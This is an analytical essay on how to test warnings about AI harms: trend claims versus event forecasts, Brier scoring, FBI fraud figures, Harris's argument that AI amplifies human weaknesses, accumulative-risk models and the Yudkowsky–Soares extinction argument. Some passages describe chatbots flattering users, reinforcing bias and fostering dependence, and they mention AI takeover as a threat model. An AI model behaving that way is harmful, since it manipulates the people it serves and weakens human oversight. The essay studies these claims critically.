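# Trend extrapolation and event forecasting for AI-enabled harms

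## What separates a claim about a trend from a forecast of an event?

Warnings about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) take two main forms. A *trend claim* is a statement that some quantity or tendency is moving in a given direction and will continue to do so, without specifying a single event. An *event forecast* is a probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. "Losses from AI-assisted fraud will keep rising" is a trend claim. "One AI-assisted fraud will cost a bank over $1 billion before 2030" becomes an event forecast once its author attaches a probability. Both concern criminals who use cloned voices, faked video or machine-written messages to steal money, and people can easily take either as support for the other.

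Someone who claims a trend commits to little more than a direction. If fraud losses fall next year, they can reply that one year of lower losses does not end a trend, and they can say the same the year after. The claim does not specify how long a fall would have to last or whose figures count, so there is no date on which it has plainly failed. Critics have this in mind when they call such warnings unfalsifiable.

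The event forecast does have a deadline. A billion-dollar fraud next March would resolve it at once, but if none occurs, it stays open until 1 January 2030. Neither outcome refutes an author who said "10%", since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The outcome can be scored, but only a long run of scores shows whether the forecaster is any good. The forecast also doesn't cover frauds below a billion dollars, which could multiply or disappear without changing how it resolves.

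### Trends, extrapolations, projections and forecasts

A claim about a trend only describes past data. In 2025 victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the office of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that collects reports of online crime, up 26% from the year before, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. There is not yet a trend for AI-related complaints, because the 2025 report was the first to count them separately (22,364 complaints, with losses of about $893 million). A forecast that these losses "will keep rising" therefore assumes a past rise that the data cannot yet show.

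*Extrapolation* extends a pattern in past data beyond the last observation. If total reported losses kept growing by 26% a year, they would reach about $53 billion in 2029. The main risk is that growth won't continue at that rate, especially when the pattern consists of one year-on-year change. Longer records help, up to a point. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of the computing power used to train leading AI models, which grew about 4.2-fold a year from 2010. The chapter adds that physical or economic limits must eventually end such growth, but that it is hard to know when. Fraud losses are limited too, at least by how much money victims have.

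A *projection* states what follows if certain conditions hold, without claiming that they will. The best-known version of the distinction between projection and prediction comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its glossary, *Annex VII* (2021), defines a projection as a potential future path of some quantity, conditional on assumptions (about economic development, say) that may or may not come true. A climate prediction is an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do, starting from a particular state, and it usually comes with probabilities. A modeller who works out the warming that would follow from very high emissions has made no mistake if governments then cut emissions, but one who predicts the next decade's temperature can't excuse an error by saying that the assumptions didn't hold.

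Specialists also mix the two up. Bray and von Storch (2009), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, surveyed climate scientists and found that about 29% associated *probable* developments with projections and about 20% associated *possible* ones with predictions, both contrary to the IPCC's usage. Bray (2013), in a blog post of the same title, reported shares of 28% and 16% when the questions were repeated. In the comments, the climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. called the distinction false. He argued that a projection is a "what if" prediction, which researchers can test against any period in which the assumed conditions occurred. Hans von Storch replied that terminology is a matter of agreement and that the difference between possible and probable justifies having two terms. Von Storch seems right about the terms, but Pielke's point about testing matters more for anyone who wants to check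 a warning, because a projection can be refuted whenever its conditions hold.

Estimates of future fraud show the same confusion. The consulting firm Deloitte published a "prediction" that fraud using generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, would cause as much as $40 billion in losses by 2027. The figure is based on assumed growth rates for different types of fraud under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI adoption. Biometric Update noted in *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* that the conservative scenario ends nearer $22 billion. A reader who sees only the top figure will mistake a projection for a forecast.

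Deloitte attaches an explicit condition to another of its estimates, which covers US losses from payments that criminals trick victims into sending. It estimates these losses at $8.3 billion in 2024 and projects a baseline of $14.9 billion for 2028, or $18.2 billion if AI-driven fraud outpaces the defences against it. Testing the higher figure would require a way to tell whether the defences had fallen behind.

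An event forecast has no such condition. A forecaster who gives the billion-dollar fraud a 10% chance has already taken into account how likely banks are to improve their defences.

### What makes an event forecast checkable

*Resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, recommends a "Clairvoyance Test" to question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* and credits the test to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria had been met.

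The billion-dollar fraud example fails this test as worded. "Cost" might mean the sum stolen or the sum still missing after recovery. A gang might take the money in forty transfers over a year, and someone would have to decide whether that was one fraud. A cloned voice might have played only a small part. *AI Voice Cloning Scams Rise, Fraud Losses Set to Soar*, in The Shib Daily, retells a case from Deloitte in which an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters who had imitated the company's chief financial officer on video. That sum is a fortieth of the threshold, and the victim was the engineering firm Arup, so the case would not have counted as a loss to a bank even if the sum had been large enough.

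Tight criteria also cause problems. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. The essay also describes a 2016 bet about cultured meat in restaurants that needed an arbiter near the end of 2021, because its terms did not define "regularly sells" or "restaurant". Such failures are fairly common even among careful question writers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled.

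A forecaster also needs an initial probability, and usually takes it from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: finding the reference class, establishing how its outcomes were distributed, and placing the new case within that distribution. The paper's example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

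Choosing a reference class is difficult. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, the same man belongs to the class of males and to the class of non-smokers, the share who live to 80 differs between them, and neither share is simply *his* chance. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised picking more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree. For the billion-dollar fraud, they disagree badly. A loss of that size looks absurd next to the AI-related complaints to the FBI, which average about $40,000 each, but much less so next to the largest frauds that banks have ever suffered. Flyvbjerg concedes that the method may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, which is a problem here because warnings about a new technology are often about such outcomes.

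### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared the two for 85 forecasts of rain at the US Weather Bureau. Rain fell only about half the time when the stated probability was 80% or more, so those forecasts were overconfident.

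Calibration is not enough by itself. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated and of no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Brier proposed a score that also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no event its usual modern form is

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

where *p* is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast that comes true scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and one that fails scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A permanent answer of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original formula adds up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so gives values twice as large, on a scale from 0 to 2.

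The score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 60% can expect a slightly worse 0.22. That difference is much smaller than the effect of luck on any one question. As Bosse and colleagues observe, each question provides a single draw, so telling a good 70% from a poor 60% takes many questions. In this example, it takes more than 300 independent questions before the better forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors, a common bar for ruling out chance. One forecast about one fraud will therefore provide very little evidence of the forecaster's skill, whatever happens to banks before 2030.

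Bosse and colleagues tested AI models from late 2025 on 1,499 questions, and the best model they report, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. About 29% of the questions resolved as "yes", so answering 29% every time would have scored roughly 0.21.

### What a trend claim needs before anyone can score it

A trend claim needs a measured quantity, a direction, a size and a date. "Losses from AI-assisted fraud will keep rising" has a direction.

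The quantity is the hardest part to specify. One candidate is the FBI's 2025 figure of $893 million for AI-assisted fraud, but the bureau warned that this could be too low, as iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims cannot always know that a machine wrote the message that fooled them. A broader candidate is the $17.7 billion that Americans lost to all cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, reported in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Deloitte's $40 billion projection starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, nearly fourteen times the FBI's AI figure for 2025, so the two almost certainly measure different things. An author who can choose among these series after the fact has a good chance of finding one that rose.

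A claim needs a size because otherwise a rise from $893 million to $894 million, which ordinary inflation could cause, would prove the author right. It also needs a date, or the author can always wait another year for it to come true.

A repaired version might be "The losses that the FBI reports for AI-related complaints will be at least 50% higher for 2028 than for 2025." That means at least $1.34 billion, which anyone can check when the FBI publishes its figures for 2028. If the claim also includes a probability, it can be graded with the Brier score. Strictly speaking, it is then an event forecast, in which the event is the published figure reaching $1.34 billion.

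Turning a claim about a trend into a forecast of an event loses some of its meaning. Losses might rise by 45% and miss the forecast's threshold, even though the author was right that they would grow. Or the FBI might change how it identifies AI-related complaints, and the number might pass the threshold with no change in fraud. Metaculus has a partial remedy. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the Clairvoyance Test, so its guidelines suggest several narrower questions, including whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking by economic output before 2050 and whether its publicly held debt will exceed 200% of output. A set of measures covers more of the original concern than any single one, although the results may conflict.

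### How either claim can be true without the other

The repaired trend claim can easily come true even if the billion-dollar forecast, given proper resolution criteria, does not. At about $40,000 per complaint, about 25,000 average cases would equal one billion-dollar theft. Losses could triple through ordinary scams on individuals without any bank losing close to a billion dollars.

The event can also happen while the trend claim fails. Suppose banks and telephone companies get better at blocking scams, so that AI-related losses fall to $600 million by 2028, but in 2027 a gang takes $1.1 billion from one bank. If the bank reports the theft to the FBI, the total rises sharply in 2027 and then falls, and losses in 2028 are still lower than in 2025. If the bank is in another country and never reports to the FBI, the theft doesn't affect the total. But if the same reported theft happens in 2028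 instead, it raises that year's total to $1.7 billion, and the trend claim comes true because of a single crime, even though every other kind of AI fraud is shrinking.

Rising annual fraud losses may still be evidence that a giant fraud is becoming more likely, for instance if the largest thefts grow along with the rest. But estimating its probability from those totals requires assuming a hazard rate (the chance per year that the event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet), which a table of annual losses does not include.

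## Why would AI amplify human weaknesses?

A single year of FBI figures cannot show that AI-related losses are rising, so anyone who expects a rise needs another reason. A common one is that AI exploits weaknesses people already have. In *Humane*, a 2019 talk, Tristan Harris said that everyone was watching for the point when technology would exceed human strengths and had missed the much earlier point when it overwhelmed human weaknesses. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google and, as a child, a magician. Magicians can exploit the limits of their audience's attention without being cleverer than the audience.

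The main example in the talk was YouTube. Its recommendation system used each person's clicks and viewing history to build a model of them, then used the model to find the videos likely to keep them watching longest. By Harris's figures, about 90% of YouTube's recommendations on the flat-earth theory supported it, compared with 20% of Google's search results. Harris acknowledged that YouTube had since reduced such recommendations, but doubted that anyone was checking for similar problems in languages the engineers did not speak.

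Harris now applies the argument to chatbots. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, Harris described social media as a "little baby AI" that only chose which posts people saw and in what order. Companies used social media to compete for attention, but they can use chatbots to compete for attachment, the kind of bond people form with a parent or a close friend. In its newsletter *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group Harris co-founded, describes a market in which companies profit from that bond.

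Harris also said in the interview that the harm from social media was foreseeable in 2013, "whether it took five years or 10 years". This is almost purely a trend claim, since it gives a direction but no date. Whether it came true is a separate question from whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have *human weaknesses*, meaning lasting tendencies, such as trusting fluent text or liking agreement, that others can exploit or make worse. (Psychology)
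2. AI systems act on these weaknesses, because companies design them to, because training rewards whatever people approve of, or because someone else uses them that way. (Technology and markets)
3. *Exposure*, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as relevant conversations or users, is growing. (Markets)
4. Personal and institutional defences adapt more slowly. (Psychology and institutions)
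5. So the harm grows.

Harris often quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, Medieval institutions, and Godlike technology". The remark covers everything in this section except the markets.

The fourth premise needs a more exact meaning for "more slowly". *Harm per exposure* is harm divided by exposure, so

total harm = exposure × harm per exposure.

If exposure grows by 50% a year, harm per exposure has to fall by a third each year to keep total harm steady. The fourth premise is that it won't fall that fast. Total harm can therefore grow even as each conversation becomes safer, so growth in the number of people using chatbots does not alone show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

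### How stable are the weaknesses?

The first premise looks like the safest. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) call systematic error in human judgement a cornerstone of experimental psychology. They say that attempts to rid people of bias completely have failed, but that humans have become less biased over the centuries. So the weaknesses can change, but perhaps too slowly to matter over the life of a few AI products.

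It is less clear whether people trust AI too much or too little. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes both *automation bias*, in which people defer uncritically to a system, and *algorithm aversion*, in which they ignore a system even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them. If both are common, the underlying weakness is poor judgement about when to trust a machine, and more AI will not necessarily produce more misplaced trust. The review describes over-reliance as often the more dangerous error. Aversion also does not protect people who don't know they are dealing with a machine, such as an employee who hears a cloned voice on the telephone.

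### How AI systems act on them

Some products target a weakness by design. Harris gives the example of Character.AI, which lets young users talk to imitations of fictional characters. According to Harris, a co-founder joked that the company was trying to replace "your mom", not Google. The joke is weak evidence of intent, but Harris's argument doesn't depend on it. Harris says that nobody at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants to harm children, and blames the incentive to win users' attention and dominate the market.

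Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people like agreement. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research showing that such training can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

AI may also amplify prejudice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that preference training teaches models to give unprejudiced answers to direct questions but leaves the underlying associations in place. In one study they cite, where dialect was the only clue to race, several widely used models assigned speakers of African American English lower-status jobs and were more likely to choose a death sentence for them. People then pick up the bias. In hiring experiments, participants who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences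 almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that these decisions flow into the data for the next model, so bias compounds from one generation to the next. They cite no study for that last step, but they do cite several in which later models were more biased than earlier ones. A loop of this kind would explain that pattern, though other causes could too.

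Criminals and propagandists can also point AI at a weakness, whatever its developer intended.

The same systems could also correct human weaknesses. An assistant could point out a flaw in its user's reasoning or warn that a message looks like a scam. Marin-Llobet and colleagues allow that removing bias completely may be more feasible in machines than in people. Companion chatbots may also do some good, since Li and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less lonely for a time after using them.

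The best reply is that corrective AI may be possible but sell badly. Harris and the podcast's host, Nate Hagens, discussed instructions that users can write to stop a chatbot from flattering them, and Harris conceded that the result is "a little bit less engaging". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a paper about human oversight of AI, mentions early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Weak demand seems plausible for companion apps, but much less so for fraud filters, because a bank loses money if its filter doesn't work.

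*Cognitive Debt* (2026) formally models part of the argument. In the model, people who hand their reasoning to AI gain at once, while the loss of skill comes later and falls partly on others, so it is rational for each person to rely on AI more than is good for everyone. Habit and competition then increase the reliance. As in the economist Hyman Minsky's account of financial crises, calm and productive periods build up fragility. Each further step of reliance adds more to the losses in a crisis than the one before. But the model leaves out the possibility that people use AI to improve their own skills, as the paper states, so it can't answer the objection about correction.

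### Does slow adoption give people time to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute both the third and fourth premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that institutions will adapt as it does. Electricity did not measurably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption figures can also overstate how much people use AI. A study found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

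Narayanan and Kapoor find that change is even slower where the stakes are high. They compiled about 50 applications that predict individuals' behavior in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still use decades-old statistical techniques. Institutions also learn from failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

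This is good evidence about hospitals, courts and stock exchanges, where a professional or a regulator usually stands between the technology and the people it could hurt. Harris worries about a teenager talking to a chatbot in a bedroom. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat social media as a case that went differently from self-driving cars. When a car crashes, people can quickly trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute. In their view, market forces were not enough to make companies act, and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

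They even describe AI as "an amplifier of existing instabilities", and list inequality, loss of social trust and the decline of the free press among the likely results. So their disagreement with Harris is partly about speed and severity. A reply on the LessWrong forum, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical but argues that they still understate how much AI could change human life.

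Individuals may also adapt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* considers the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a multi-step plan. That makes learning harder, though not impossible, and the difference is smaller for an ordinary chatbot, whose answers people can check much as they check search results.

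Harris's interview contains evidence that institutions act on harms from technology, but also that they can be slow. By Harris's count, 35 US states had some form of phone-free school policy by March 2026, and 28 had laws on political deepfakes (faked video or audio of politicians). The school policies came more than a decade after Harris first saw the problem.

In the interview, Harris and Hagens reported opposite trends in the emails they get from people who believe that they and an AI have solved the world's problems. Harris used to get four or five a week, but the number had fallen, which he attributed to companies making their models less flattering. Hagens said his had risen from one a week to about six. Neither man's inbox is a reliable measure of the wider trend.

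### Harms that weaken the defences

The argument so far supports only the conclusion that harm will grow. Two philosophers also ask whether many small harms could end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically one in which a superintelligent AI pursues a goal at humanity's expense. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse. More generally, *accumulative risk* is risk that builds up through many small harms instead of one decisive event.

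The two hypotheses also differ in their causes. A decisive catastrophe starts from one source, spreads almost everywhere and accelerates without any effective check. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each do local damage that spreads through only some parts of society, until the separate problems begin to reinforce one another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, existing distrust worsens the unrest, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars. The attack is severe in itself, but recovery is difficult because of the earlier damage.

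Kasirzadeh does not assign the scenario a probability. The time axis in the diagram of the two paths has no units, and the accumulative path zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not refute the scenario. To the objection that the model is too complex to be useful for prediction, Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers could monitor thresholds and early warning signs. But the paper also lists how to identify those signs as an open question. Until someone answers it, researchers may find it hard to tell a society close to collapse from one with ordinary troubles.

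Bales (2025) states the assumptions behind *A polycrisis threat model for AI* more explicitly. Bales assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for humans to keep up (at least with the help of AI tools), and that no AI agent will pursue its goals without limit. Bales doesn't argue for these assumptions, so the model is a projection that depends on them being true, at least at the start.

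The model itself makes three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment. Together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, so that for two harms A and B

harm(A and B together) ≫ harm(A) + harm(B).

The total harm could be large enough to cause or be an existential catastrophe, through extreme concentration of power, a gradual loss of human control, or an AI takeover that a weakened society fails to stop.

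Most of the case for the second claim is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people can buy protection from many of the effects and so have less reason to act, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. This considerably strengthens the fourth premise of the amplification argument, because the harm would weaken defences that already lag behind it.

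The weak point of Bales's model is that it leaves out developments that might reduce harm. Bales acknowledges in footnotes that AI might improve phishing detection, help to combat disinformation or increase state capacity, and that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation. Bales sets these possibilities aside to explore how things could go badly wrong, and says that a full evaluation would have to show that the benefits don't prevent the harms. That is reasonable in a study of possible failures, but it means that the model can't be used to judge whether total harm is likely to rise. Narayanan and Kapoor think that accumulating social risks are serious but unlikely to be existential.

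### Harm without an incident

If harm accumulates in this way, safety tests that look at one answer at a time may miss it. Li and colleagues call this *trajectory neglect*: people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because they focus on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider alternatives.

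They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. The first is *salience*. A dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no comparable record. The second is *attribution*. People bring their own troubles to the conversation, so if a user becomes lonelier, the chatbot may be a cause of the loneliness, a response to it, or both. The third is *measurement*. Researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

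Li and colleagues also suspect that chatbots form a tighter feedback loop than social media feeds. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, while a chatbot can write a new answer to the user's latest objection. It can also store what worked in a conversation about the user's job and reuse it in one about their marriage. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and don't compare the strength of the two effects.

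They also acknowledge that repeated use is not harmful in itself, since people learn through repetition and go back to advice that helps them. Anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome and show how AI use contributes to it. Otherwise the thesis would be very hard to refute, because its supporters could explain any lack of evidence by saying the harm is difficult to see.

### What would count against each premise

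In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that people moved towards their view after OpenAI's disappointing release of GPT-5. A single product shouldn't settle whether their view is right, so a fair test of its premises has to cover several generations of models.

The premise about psychology would be doubtful if long-term users steadily got better at telling good AI advice from bad and kept that skill when they switched to an unfamiliar system.

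Marin-Llobet and colleagues have proposed something close to a test of the premise that AI systems act on weaknesses. They want a public register of model biases, based on indirect tests that auditors repeat on each new model. A lasting fall in covert bias would count against the premise. So would a similar fall in flattery, especially if users chose the blunter assistants when both kinds cost the same. We would learn little about criminals from either result. A fall in the share of attempted scams that succeed, even as more scammers use AI, would be the telling evidence in their case.

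Exposure is the easiest to check, as long as researchers count hours or conversations. The number of users is a poor guide to it, as the 2024 figures on working hours show. If the time people spend with assistants and companions levelled off, the third premise would fail, but total harm could still rise if each hour became more dangerous.

The premise about defences would be false if harm per exposure fell faster than exposure grew for several years in a row. Effective rules arriving within a year or two of a new harm, instead of a decade later, would also be evidence against it. Kasirzadeh and Bales make the stronger claim that the harms wear down the defences themselves. The best evidence against that claim would be governments handling each new AI-related shock faster than the one before.

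## Can the direction be foreseen when the events cannot?

Someone could accept every premise of the amplification argument and still have no idea which scam or which chatbot will cause harm. Many people who warn about AI similarly claim to know the eventual outcome but not the events that will lead to it. Forecasters usually predict the near future better than the distant future, so anyone who claims the reverse needs to explain why.

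### Hard calls and easy calls

The best-known attempt is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would kill every human. In the introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", a hard call is a question about the future that nobody can answer with confidence, like the year such an AI will arrive. They think what would happen afterwards is an easy call.

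One part of the book tells how a fictional AI named Sable destroys humanity. *One Extinction Scenario*, a page on the book's website, says that this story "isn't a prediction". Each turn in the plot may be plausible, but after a few of them the whole path is very unlikely. The page argues that the outcome is more predictable than the path because many paths lead to it. Where possible, the story gives several options for what the AI does next, to illustrate that it ends badly whichever one the AI takes.

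Pinball shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. The research group AI Impacts calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the table's disks. After 12 collisions, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks themselves, so nobody can predict the path any further. But every player knows that the ball will end up in the drain if they leave the flippers alone, because the table slopes and gravity pulls the ball down whichever way it bounces.

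Gravity can make an endpoint predictable even when the path to it is not. Whether anything does the same for AI came up in 2024, after MIRI (2024) announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In the comments on the forum copy of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Matthew Barnett, a critic of MIRI, called the idea that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points "a cop-out". Another commenter replied that we can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 but not about the weather in two months.

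The climate example works only conditionally, because estimates for 2100 are mostly what the IPCC defines as projections, which depend on future emissions. Physicists also know how greenhouse gases trap heat, and have tested that knowledge. Others in the discussion mentioned chess, where a person can't foresee the moves of the program Stockfish but can foresee losing to it. Sceptics asked why humanity and AI should resemble two players in a game that only one can win, and whether the AI would want to win at all. In pinball, chemistry and chess, people have watched the same process reach the same end many times.

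For AI-assisted fraud, the best candidate for a force that makes the direction predictable is profit. Criminals will copy whichever trick works, as they have for a long time, so a forecaster need not know the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on the claim that training gives AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that the systems will act on them once they are powerful enough, but nobody has yet seen that process run to its end.

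### Pattern prediction

The economist Friedrich Hayek defended a modest version of the same idea in *The theory of complex phenomena*, an essay from the early 1960s. In economies and living things, too many factors interact for anyone to collect the data an exact forecast would require. But we can still use a theory to work out what kind of pattern to expect, which Hayek called *pattern prediction*. One of his examples was natural selection. Biologists can't say which species will evolve next, but the theory rules out many outcomes, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

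This kind of prediction is harder to refute than an exact one. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists should prefer theories that are easy to refute. For example, a theory that a planet moves in a circle is easier to refute than one that it moves in an ellipse, because fewer measurements can refute it. Hayek was willing to accept weaker tests in return for some understanding of complex systems.

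In his introduction to a reprint of the essay, Mihnea Moldoveanu questions whether the sacrifice is necessary. Researchers can't predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, because tiny differences at the start become enormous later. But they can choose a better quantity to predict, such as the point where orderly behaviour gives way to chaos, and test that prediction precisely.

Something similar might work for fraud. Nobody knows who the next victim will be. But if AI is driving the losses, they should grow fastest where a voice or face serves as proof of identity, and slowest where banks require a second check. If losses grew equally fast in both places, that would count against AI being the cause.

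*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scott Scheall's paper on Hayek's method, describes a further difficulty. Besides lacking data, researchers may have a model so incomplete that even perfect data would not yield a full explanation. The amplification argument has this problem because it doesn't specify how quickly people learn to resist a new kind of manipulation. Even a complete record of chatbot conversations would therefore not tell us whether harm will rise.

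### A trend is not a law

Popper's own objection is more fundamental. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the belief that history follows laws of development, and Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes its main passages. Popper uses the example of a thread breaking. To predict the break, we need both a law of nature and the particular conditions. The law is that threads of this type break under more than a certain weight, and the conditions are that this thread can hold one pound and someone has hung two pounds on it.

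A trend only describes what has happened so far. Even a trend with a good explanation lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Karl Marx, for example, described a trend towards an accumulation of "means of production", such as factories and machines. Popper pointed out that we should hardly expect this trend to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He said the central mistake of historicists is to forget such conditions and treat a trend as a law. His remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which the trend would disappear.

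Popper's argument excludes only predictions of history that depend on the growth of knowledge, since nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. In a preface quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepts that economists can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. But AI-related harm depends on new discoveries, both by criminals and by the people trying to stop them. Researchers may find a cheap way to detect cloned voices next year, or criminals may find a way around every detector.

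Anyone who predicts rising harm from AI should state the conditions the prediction depends on. For fraud, these are at least that convincing fakes stay cheap, criminals can still reach large numbers of people, banks and telephone companies don't start blocking a much larger share of attempts, and the FBI doesn't change how it counts. For flattery or emotional dependence, the important conditions are commercial. Companies must keep earning money from users' attention, and developers must keep training models to win users' approval. Harris comes close to stating such a condition by blaming incentives, since incentives can change.

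Authors can also misuse conditions. "Fraud will grow unless defences catch up" cannot be refuted if the only sign of defences catching up is that fraud stops growing. The condition has to be observable independently of the harm. For example, an author could say that losses will rise as long as banks hold fewer than 5% of unusual transfers for a second check. That claim would be wrong if losses fell while banks stayed below 5%.

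Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, points out that we can never be certain of having considered all the conditions on which a trend depends, however careful our list, so we can't say how long the trend will last. That is a good reason to prefer short horizons, because a forgotten condition has less time to change in three years than in thirty.

### Why a detailed story is less likely

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a path that depends on a few plausible choices is improbable. This follows from the *conjunction rule*: two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

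P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

For a story with several steps, multiply the probability of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that a story about an AI disaster has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing to object to, but the probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. To give the story even odds, every step would have to be about 93% likely.

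People can judge a detailed story more likely than the broader event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students in April 1982 about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake, even though every flood caused that way would also count as a flood in North America.

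Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group's average estimate of the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 was 0.14%. Another group's average estimate for both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the forecast less probable, but the average estimate was more than three times as high. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "a break in relations without an invasion".

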